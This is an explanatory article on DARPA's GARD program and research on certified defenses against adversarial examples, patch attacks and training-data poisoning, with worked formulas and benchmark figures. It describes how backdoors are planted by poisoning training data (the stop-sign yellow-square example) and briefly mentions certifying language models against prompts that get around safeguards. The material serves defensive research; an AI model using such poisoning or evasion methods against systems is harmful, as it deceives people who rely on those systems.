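# DARPA GARD's research on provable and general defenses against attacks on machine learning, 2019–2024

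## What did GARD ask its researchers to achieve, and how was success to be measured?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a four-year research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds early-stage technology. DARPA announced it in February 2019, the first teams started work that December, and the program wound down in 2024. A machine learning model learns a task, such as recognizing objects in pictures, from examples. GARD focused on deception attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the data going into a model to make it give wrong answers. University and company teams worked on the theory of these attacks, defenses against them, and a shared system for testing the defenses.

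### Attacks, threat models and certificates

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduced GARD with a case in which visual alterations to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human would have had no trouble with it. This is an evasion attack, a change to an input at test time, after training, that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead use a poisoning attack. For example, they might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them and label those pictures "speed limit". The trained model would then read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any that had a yellow square. Researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor.

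Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, so every claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. A common threat model for photographs lets the attacker change every pixel, but each only by a small amount, for example 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Researchers state such limits with an ℓp norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which the 8-step limit restricts. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A sticker breaks the 8-step limit because turning a dark pixel white changes it by up to 255 steps. Stickers belong to a different threat model, the patch attack, in which the attacker may change pixels arbitrarily but only inside one small region. A model that is robust under one of these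 threat models may still fail under the other.

Adversarial training hardens a model against a chosen threat model. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for the worst permitted alteration of each training picture, and the model is then adjusted to label the altered pictures correctly. The resulting model is often much harder to fool, but the only evidence for this is that the attacks people tried did not work. A certificate is stronger evidence because it is a proof, for one test input, that no attack within the threat model can change the model's prediction. For the stop-sign photograph and the 8-step limit, it would cover every picture within 8 steps of the original, including alterations that no attack algorithm has yet found. It would not protect against the sticker. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct, since a model can give the same wrong label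 to every permitted alteration. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for a stated attack size, alongside clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly.

### The state of the field in 2019

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, is numbered HR001119S0026, which GARD-funded papers sometimes cite in their acknowledgements. The call described an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers would publish a defense against the known attacks, and others would soon find an attack that got around it. The field was growing pessimistic, and some recent theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable.

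DARPA singled out adversarial training as the promising exception because it works against any algorithm that produces changes of the permitted kind. But the agency thought it was slow and, more seriously, that it protected only against changes measured in one metric fixed in advance, so an attacker who used a different metric could still succeed.

Evidence for this diagnosis arrived soon after the program began. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its authors circumvented thirteen published defenses, all of which had come with evaluations that appeared to show robustness. For each defense, they read the paper for reasons it might fail, studied the source code, and then built an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with full knowledge of its target. The authors concluded that a convincing claim for a defense has to rest on a strong adaptive evaluation,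 not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

### Objectives, teams and phases

DARPA set three objectives: a sound theoretical foundation for defensible AI, defense algorithms that are principled and general, and an evaluation framework built around realistic scenarios. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager at the launch, said, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, succeeded her shortly before the work started. About two years in, he told Federal News Network that the program included theory because of "the unknown attack", meaning one that nobody had thought of yet.

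The objectives became three lines of work:

- TA1.1, theoretical foundations. Teams were to find what makes models vulnerable and derive defenses whose performance bounds depend explicitly on the threat scenario and the resources available.
- TA1.2, principled defenses, which DARPA called the heart of the program. Teams were to build working defenses and put them through the program's evaluations.
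- TA2, the evaluation testbed. An organization that won a place in TA1 could not also work on TA2, so that nobody would be grading their own defense.

All TA1 teams had to work on still images and at least one of audio and video. They could address evasion, poisoning, or both. The 48-month program had three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the others 18 months each. Phase 1 dealt with single sensors, such as one camera. Phase 2 added multiple sensors, combinations of attacks, and backdoors. Phase 3 moved on to mixed inputs such as sound with video, defenses that adapt while in use, and white-box attackers, who know the full model, including its weights.

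DARPA set numerical targets for TA1.2 teams. It asked TA1.1 teams for publishable papers and "measurable contributions" to goals such as identifying the factors behind vulnerability, and it encouraged but did not require them to use the testbed. This difference matters for GARD's provable research because a TA1.1 team could satisfy the terms of its award by proving a theorem about a narrow threat model, with no score measuring how much the theorem helped against a physical attack such as a sticker on a sign.

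### What DARPA ruled out

DARPA wanted defenses that covered whole classes of threat, so it would not fund work devoted solely to defenses against specific attacks. It also excluded methods that focused solely on detecting attacks. Detection could be part of a defense, and DARPA listed it among the subjects GARD would consider, but a system that recognizes a hostile input still lacks a correct answer. Robustness to ordinary random noise was also out of scope, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never generate.

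GARD's most debatable rule was that it would rely exclusively on published attacks. Inventing new ones to advance their own research was out of scope for the funded teams. The testbed team would add attacks as they appeared in the literature, adapting them to GARD's scenarios where necessary, and the government would renegotiate the work if there were too few. The rule kept a defense program from turning into an attack program, but it is hard to reconcile with the record of the thirteen broken defenses, which were broken by attacks designed for them individually. A new defense may well survive every published attack simply because nobody has yet seriously tried to break it.

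DARPA responded to the problem in other ways. The public documentation for Armory, the testbed that came out of TA2, lists adaptive attacks among the threats for its image classification scenario (*Scenarios*). DARPA (2021) acknowledged that developers often believe a defense works against a range of attacks, then find that minor deviations defeat it. Google Research contributed a set of deliberately broken "test dummies" for researchers to practice finding faults.

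### The two scores

DARPA's main measures of success compare four accuracies on the same task. N is the model's accuracy with no attack. P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. B is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M the accuracy under attack with the new one. From these come the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

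DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores, so a perfect defense scores 1. DIBD compares how much accuracy the new defense and the baseline each restore, and a score above 1 means the new defense restores more.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and an attack brings it down to 10%. The baseline defense lifts it back to 40%, and a new defense to 58%. The attack has cost 80 points, of which the new defense restores 48 and the baseline 30. DFOM is 48/80 = 0.6 and DIBD is 48/30 = 1.6. DARPA's targets, each of which a defense had to exceed, were these:

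| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Phase 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Phase 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defense in the example passes Phase 1 for images but fails Phase 2 on both scores. To pass Phase 2, it would have to keep more than 70% accuracy under attack. It could not pass Phase 3, because a DIBD above 3 would require an accuracy above 100%.

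This oddity follows from the formulas. Dividing the top and bottom of DIBD by N − P shows that DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM. If a defense cannot do better under attack than the undefended model does without one, its own DFOM is at most 1, and its DIBD is at most 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. A DIBD above 3 is then possible only where the baseline restores less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a DIBD above 100 only where it restores less than 1%. In the example, that means a baseline that lifts accuracy from 10% to no more than 10.8%. (A defended model could in principle beat N, but defenses usually cost some accuracy.)

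So meeting the Phase 3 targets for sound and video depended on the baseline being weak as well as on the new defense being strong. DARPA may have expected the baselines there to be nearly useless. It noted in 2019 that research on audio attacks was a fraction of that on images, and that the literature contained no physical audio attacks or defenses. But any real progress in the baseline defense makes a target of this kind unattainable.

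DIBD therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. DARPA suggested "the Madry defense", a form of adversarial training, as an example. The baseline that Armory lists for most of its image scenarios is JPEG compression, which saves the picture in a lossy format in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for one such scenario, in which a patch is meant to make an object detector report an object of the attacker's choosing. On 100 test images, an attack called Masked PGD succeeded 99% of the time both with and without the defense. Another attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without the defense and 61% with it. If the share of images on which the attack fails is used as a stand-in for accuracy, B − P is zero for Masked PGD and negative for Robust DPatch, so DIBD is meaningless for both.

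DARPA wanted the scores reported as distributions over random samples of inputs, with the phase targets "in the 90th percentile" of the resulting values. It presumably meant that nine samples in ten should reach the target, but a defense that reached it on only one sample in ten would also fit the wording. The agency planned to consider computation, energy use and the attacker's need for information alongside the two scores, but set no numerical goals for these three measures.

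Neither score gives credit for a proof, which is the largest gap for a program with "guaranteeing" in its name. Two defenses that both keep 58% accuracy under the testbed's attacks would have the same DFOM, even if only one had certificates for 50% of the test inputs. A stronger attack within the same threat model could reduce the uncertified defense's accuracy to zero, but could not reduce the certified defense's accuracy below 50%.

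### Who received the money

Draper told Federal News Network that 13 performers, DARPA's word for funded organizations, were working on GARD. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast episode, he said there were 15 partners. The episode's page links to 14, including Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, MIT, IBM, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit research company. The counts probably differ because some organizations worked under others. Universities did most of the work on algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing.

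HigherGov, a site that republishes federal award records, lists three of the agreements under their award numbers. The University of Maryland received $3,077,884 for December 2019 to May 2024 (HigherGov's *HR00112020007*), the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago received $3,088,765 over nearly the same period (HigherGov's *HR00112020003*), and the University of Southern California received $4,859,695 from January 2020 (HigherGov's *HR00112020009*). These pages are only copies of the official record, but the University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* gives the same figure for Maryland's award, rounded. DARPA committed the money in steps, starting Maryland's award at $186,000 for the first year and increasing it later.

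One of the three goals of Tom Goldstein's team at Maryland was to develop defenses with "certifiable guarantees", or proofs, as well as empirical strength. Intel was the prime contractor for a joint team with Georgia Tech, and described the effort only as multimillion-dollar. UW-Madison's *Teaching machine learning to check senses may avoid sophisticated attacks* (2020) reported that Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, also on the podcast's list, led a group with colleagues at Michigan and Toronto on a $2.7 million DARPA grant. Jha illustrated the trade-off between robustness and usefulness with an algorithm that calls every object a cat, which would be very hard to attack but of little use.

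### Did the defenses meet the targets?

The public record does not show whether the funded teams met the phase targets. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, describes the aims and the released tools but contains no evaluation results. Armory's documentation has results for baseline models and baseline defenses but no scores for the funded teams. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's report of his remarks, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), includes no DFOM or DIBD figures. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

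In the 2023 podcast, a year before GARD ended, Draper said he did not expect any one defense to be perfect forever, since no such "silver bullet" had ever turned up in cybersecurity either. He wished for a measure like the one cryptographers have, who can judge how much security they are getting from the length of a key. In machine learning, he said, "the practice is ahead of the theory", and the theory still had a long way to go.

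## What can be guaranteed about an input altered at test time?

A defense against evasion attacks can guarantee a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to a given input can alter the model's answer. When GARD's teams started work, the most practical way to compute this radius for a large network was randomized smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had proved the method's tightest guarantee earlier in 2019. The University of Maryland team built on their theorem, first to find the method's limits and then to adapt it to attacks that use stickers.

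### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one, called the base classifier. The defender adds random noise to a picture, drawing a separate number for each pixel value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and records the label the base classifier gives the noisy picture. The defender repeats this many times with fresh noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

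Let p1 be the winning label's share of the votes and p2 the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture smaller than the following ℓ2 distance can alter the winner:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 maps to 0, 0.9 to about 1.28, and 0.1 to about −1.28.

The formula comes from calculating how much a shift can change the votes. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r, but it still overlaps the old cloud, so many of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, the shift lowers the leader's position on the bell curve by r/σ and raises the rival's by the same amount, so the two meet when r equals the radius above.

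Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the vote splits 90% to 10%. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The answer would stay the same whether an attacker used all of that on a single color value, moving it by about 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or spread it thinly over the whole picture.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including networks too large for older certification methods, which trace the range of possible values through every layer. For the guarantee to be useful, though, the base classifier has to recognize very noisy pictures. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also narrows the vote's margin.

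A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute p1 exactly for a deep network. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the classifications of 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to get a lower bound on p1, and assumed that all the remaining votes went to a single other class. Its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

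### Why large images are harder

The radius of 0.64 is an ℓ2 distance, while a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel is an ℓ∞ limit. If a picture has d values and each changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 distance is at most ε√d, so the certificate covers every ε up to 0.64/√d.

Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d is 3,072. The certificate covers changes of up to about 3 brightness levels to every value at once. For a 224 × 224 color image, a common size for the 1,000-class benchmark ImageNet, d is 150,528 and the certificate covers only 0.42 of a level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change of less than one level, so as an ℓ∞ certificate it covers no change that such a file could contain.

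Kumar and colleagues, whose paper acknowledges GARD's solicitation, proved that replacing Gaussian noise with other noise from a very broad class does not give similar guarantees for ℓp norms with p above 2. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would work for other norms. If the noise in each value is independent, identically distributed and symmetric, the largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify shrinks in proportion to d^(−(1/2−1/p)), where d is the number of values in the picture. For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, so the size of the picture does not matter. For ℓ∞ the radius shrinks as 1/√d, just as with Gaussian noise.

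One base classifier is enough to prove the limit. It uses only the sum of a picture's d values, and answers "class one" when the sum is low and "class two" when it is high. If the attacker raises every value by a tiny amount ε, the sum rises by εd. The noise largely cancels, because the sum of d independent noise values, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of only σ√d. For large d, this sum is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of the noise in each pixel. The attacker's shift therefore outweighs the noise and flips the vote once ε is roughly σ/√d. A smoothing certificate that uses only p1 and p2 must hold for every base classifier with those vote shares, including this one, so it cannot guarantee robustness to larger changes in every value.

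With σ at 0.5 and a 90–10 vote, their bound is about 1.7 times what Gaussian noise already achieves. No noise of this kind could certify more than about 5 levels on CIFAR-10 or 0.7 of a level on the larger picture. Uniform noise does much worse, even though it fills a box and so looks like a natural match for ℓ∞. Its radius shrinks as 1/d, which at the same σ gives less than a sixth of a level on CIFAR-10.

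Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a similar limit at about the same time in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Their theorem covers any noise distribution, even one where the noise is correlated between pixels. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the image's d values, until the noise obscures the image. They concluded that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius close to the best that smoothing can certify.

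Cohen and colleagues, however, argued that a classifier should tolerate more noise in a larger version of the same picture, because it contains the same information many times over. If σ could grow with √d, that growth would offset the loss in certified radius. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, and at low noise the certified radius did increase with resolution, even for p above 2. But people usually use high-resolution pictures for harder tasks. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, at the same σ, the typical ℓ2 radius barely grew, so the radii for higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

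Neither theorem rules out ℓ∞ certificates altogether. The Maryland bound might not apply to a method that uses more information about the base classifier than its vote shares, and Kumar and colleagues suggested noise that adapts to the input. But GARD's goal was defenses that cover whole classes of threat, and the theorems were an early sign that a proof for one norm might guarantee almost nothing for another.

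### Certifying against a sticker

Gaussian smoothing offers little protection against a patch attack. Turning a 5 × 5 block of a CIFAR-10 picture from black to white changes 75 color values by the full range, an ℓ2 distance of about 8.7, which is more than thirteen times the radius in the example. A defender can instead make use of the fact that a patch is confined to one part of the picture.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which also acknowledges GARD's solicitation, uses this by hiding most of the picture instead of adding noise. Its base classifier receives one narrow column of the picture, s pixels wide, with all other pixels replaced by a special value that marks them as hidden. It classifies the picture once for each column position, moving the column one pixel to the right each time and wrapping around at the edge.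 Each classification counts as one vote, and the final label is the one with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide can touch only m + s − 1 of these columns. At worst, the attacker switches all their votes from the leading label to a rival, which shrinks the lead by 2(m + s − 1). The image is therefore certified if the lead is at least that large. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order, so if the rival comes first, the lead must be one vote larger.

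In a picture 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 4-pixel columns. Each of those columns can switch its vote from the leader to the rival, so certification requires a lead of at least 16 votes, or 17 if the tie-break favors the rival. A vote of 25 to 7 is enough because the worst possible attack leaves it at 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie, so it is certified only if the leader wins ties.

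Unlike ordinary randomized smoothing, this defense involves no sampling. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 columns, so the defender can count the votes from all of them, and the certificate is certain. An earlier defense by the same researchers, designed for attackers who change scattered pixels, had to sample because it kept 45 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. Counting every column instead of sampling also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4% in a validation test. The same style of vote counting later gave certificates for altered training data.

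The base classifier can also abstain or vote for several labels at once. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 but raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 22% to 53%, probably because many columns of a digit image are blank and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of columns. A patch touches (m + s − 1)² blocks, and the counting works the same way, but columns gave better results.

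For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the column defense reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the previous certified defense, which Tom Goldstein and others at Maryland had helped develop. The older method still did better on handwritten digits, with 60.4% certified accuracy against 52.4%. On ImageNet, where the column defense's developers had not expected the older method to work at all, the column defense certified 13.9% of test images against 42 × 42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy. The best uncertified defense of the time had much higher clean accuracy, at 71%, but kept only about 14% accuracy once researchers attacked it properly.

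### How far have patch certificates come?

Much of the later improvement came from better base classifiers. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), Salman, Jain and colleagues kept the column method but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of a picture, while a vision transformer splits the picture into tiles and can skip the hidden ones. The change more than doubled certified accuracy on ImageNet and made the defense much faster.

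Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, reversed the method by hiding only a small part of the picture. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies, and certifies a picture if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. If a certified picture is attacked, the mask that covers the patch leaves exactly what it would have left of the clean picture, so the classifier gives the right label whatever second mask the defender adds. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding the covering mask as the second one restores the right label. The defender can therefore reject any label that changes when some second mask is added.

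The table compares the three methods for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image or 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, though Salman and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 patch as 4 × 4. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| Salman and colleagues | 69.3 | 38.3 | 90.8 | 67.6 |
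| Xiang and colleagues | 83.9 | 62.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 |

The last pair of CIFAR-10 figures comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for its own, faster method. The method's voting rule looks unsound, though. The masks are arranged so that exactly k of them cover any patch, and the rule accepts a label that appears exactly k times. If an attacker lets one extra masked copy return the right label, that label appears k + 1 times, and the rule falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control.

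Progress on benchmarks also does not automatically carry over to the stop-sign problem that DARPA used to introduce GARD. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German traffic-sign benchmark with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, it certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. A single mask can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and with the smaller classifier PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Training on masked pictures raised the best result to 60.0%, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The test used digital patches, not printed stickers.

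All these figures also assume a single patch, and certifying against two is much harder. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, found that two recent defenses could not certify any 224 × 224 picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, reported 46.3% accuracy on ImageNet under four patches, each covering 1% of the picture, but they measured this under one attack, and it is not a certificate. A patch certificate also does not protect against other kinds of change. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own column model with small changes to every pixel, it did somewhat worse than an undefended model.

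### Is a certificate worth anything in use?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They mainly object that a certificate measures the distance from whatever input the model receives to the nearest input with a different label. If an attacker has already altered the received input, the model may give it a wrong label and certify that label. In the extreme case, a classifier like Jha's, which calls everything a cat, would certify every input. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information.

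They also point out that an attacker can switch to a norm the certificate does not cover, which is the dimension problem again. Published certificates could help an attacker by showing how far to move an input. An organization that is told it has a "guarantee" may drop its other precautions.

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean, labeled test pictures. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on those pictures under every attack in the threat model. Leaked certificates may make larger attacks easier, but they cannot push accuracy below that bound. Certified accuracy does not guarantee the prediction for a single picture of unknown origin, and Xiang and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to guarantee individual pictures "in the wild".

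A certificate for the received picture can also cover the original, because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker moved a picture by at most 0.5, the original lies within 0.5 of the picture that arrived. If the arriving picture has a certified radius of 0.64, the original falls inside it and must get the same label, so the attack did not change the answer. A wrong label can still come with a certificate, but only if the model would have been wrong anyway or the attacker moved the picture further than the radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against an attacker with a known limit, but they give too little weight to how much a user can learn from the certificate in that case.

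This reply is sound for patches, but an attack can leave the picture that arrives without a certificate. In the column example, an attack could turn the 25–7 vote into 17–15, which is too close to certify. Only a unanimous 32–0 vote would still qualify after the worst attack, which would make it 24–8, and then only if the leader wins ties. PatchCleanser has a more basic problem. Its certificate requires the model to give the same answer wherever the masks are placed, but if the patch fools the undefended model, the answer changes when a mask covers the patch.

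Zhou and colleagues got around this by using up to four masks at a time and different rules for clean and attacked pictures. When they attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches, their method returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% of the pictures that fooled the undefended model. The masking defense they compared it with certified none. With 32-pixel patches, their method certified 24.8%. But it did worse on clean pictures, certifying 39.5% against 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% for the other defense.

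The part of the critique that still holds is that all of these guarantees require the attacker to have stayed within the threat model. A picture doesn't show whether its attacker used one sticker or two. A certificate is therefore most useful where something outside the model limits the attacker, and it is hard to see what would do that on an open road.

### Language models

Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang of Maryland and Andrew Wilson of New York University are sharing a $1.8 million DARPA award to look for guarantees of this sort in language models, according to an undated announcement by TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. The announcement does not name the DARPA program. The researchers want models to give stable answers when a user rephrases a prompt, cope with unfamiliar tasks, and resist prompts written to get around their safeguards. They plan to use smoothing,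 among other tools, and Feizi described the goal as "a certifiable safety net".

Choosing the threat model may be the hard part. Small changes in brightness rarely alter what a photograph shows, but a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The number of changed words could be used in a proof, but it would be a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

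## What can be guaranteed when the training data has been altered?

A certificate against poisoning guarantees that a model's answer for one test input would stay the same if an attacker inserted or deleted up to a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) produced the first certificates of this general kind. Three follow-up papers from Maryland refined the method, tested its limits and tried it on a larger dataset. All four papers acknowledge GARD's solicitation.

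### One example, one vote

The defender divides the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each example into a number. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the total by k and used the remainder as the part number. The result depends only on the picture itself, so an attacker cannot move a picture to another part by adding or removing others. The defender trains a separate model on each part. At test time every model classifies the input, and the defense outputs the most common label, breaking ties by the same rule as the patch defense.

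Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part of the training set, and so affects only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example lets the attacker choose that model's vote. The other models stay exactly the same if training is deterministic, so the defender sorts the examples and fixes the random seeds. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the patch defense, with parts of the training set in place of columns of a picture. The prediction is guaranteed not to change if the total number of insertions and deletions is at most half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the lead before halving.

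Suppose 250 models vote 130 to 80 for the leading label, with the other 40 votes scattered. Inserting 25 pictures could at worst move 25 votes to the runner-up, which would tie the two labels at 105 votes each. The prediction therefore tolerates 25 insertions if the leading label wins ties and 24 if the runner-up does. Altering an existing picture counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered picture may land in a different part of the training data, so the prediction tolerates 12 altered pictures under either tie rule.

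The defender can compute this guarantee without a clean training set. If the winning label has a large enough lead among models trained on the poisoned data, it would also win with the clean data, because the two datasets differ by only a few insertions and deletions. The guarantee also covers backdoors, such as the yellow square on the stop sign. If the vote on a sign with a yellow square is certified for 20 insertions, and the attacker inserted no more than 20 pictures, the poisoning did not change the label, though the label could still be wrong for another reason.

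### The price of small parts

The largest possible certificate is k/2, which a unanimous vote would give, so defending against many poisoned examples requires many parts. But more parts mean less data for each model. This table shows the largest attack for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified, along with clean accuracy. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and the traffic signs are German.

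| Training set | What the attacker may do | Parts | Attack size certified for half the images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | Insert or delete | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
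| Traffic signs | Flip labels | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nine is about one in 5,600. With 50 parts, each model learns from about 1,000 images and alone is right 56% of the time. Voting raises that to 70%. With 250 parts, each model learns from about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, and the smaller winning margins cancel out the benefit of having more models vote. Digits are much easier to classify. A model trained on about 20 digit images is right half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time.

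The label-flip rows come from a semi-supervised version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Each model can therefore learn from all the training pictures without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. The defender sorts the pictures and assigns them to parts in turn, so flipping a label cannot move a picture to another part. On CIFAR-10, the models had about 50 labels each and were right 76% of the time. The best earlier method certified half the images against 175 label flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

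These certificates are large because the threat model lets the attacker change only labels. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, a specialized version certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The two digits look so different that the images separate into two groups without labels, which are needed only to identify which group is which. Defending against an attacker who can also add images is much harder.

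*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained somewhat larger certificates from the same amount of data per model. Its method, Finite Aggregation, cuts the training set into smaller parts and gives each part to several models. In one CIFAR-10 setting, each part went to 32 models, and there were 1,600 models instead of 50. A poisoned example then reaches 32 models, still 2% of the votes, but the defender can calculate the damage more precisely. Suppose 20 of those models vote for the leader, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other labels. Switching all 32 to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two votes for each model that chose the leader and one for each that chose another label, which gives 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes instead of 64.

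The share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with clean accuracy unchanged. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, but many settings gained less than one point and a few got slightly worse. These gains are modest, given that they required training and running 32 times as many models.

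### Is there a limit that no defense can beat?

The small CIFAR-10 certificates might reflect a weak method or a hard problem. The same three researchers proposed an answer in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a particular input accurately, no defense that learns from N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random draw of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

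If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. A defender who gives each model n examples has N/n models. If 70% of them vote for the right label and 30% for a single rival, the lead is 0.4 × N/n and the certificate is 0.2 × N/n, which matches the limit except for the constant. The constant matters in practice because a defense five times better would still be consistent with the conjecture. Under the conjecture, models that learn from less data are a more promising route to larger certificates than better voting methods.

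Wang and colleagues tested that advice with stronger data augmentation, training on automatically altered copies of each picture. Their CIFAR-10 models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the attack size that the defense could certify roughly doubled. On traffic signs it more than tripled. Neither gain reduced accuracy, and both were much larger than those of Finite Aggregation. Still, doubling the certified attack size from nine images to about 18 covers only about one in 2,800 CIFAR-10 training images.

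No general proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared. Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified problems: matching k kinds of input to k labels, learning inputs that have nothing in common and so can only be memorized, and classifying points when each class is a round Gaussian cloud. In each problem, the share of poison that defeats any defense is inversely proportional to the number of clean examples a learner needs.

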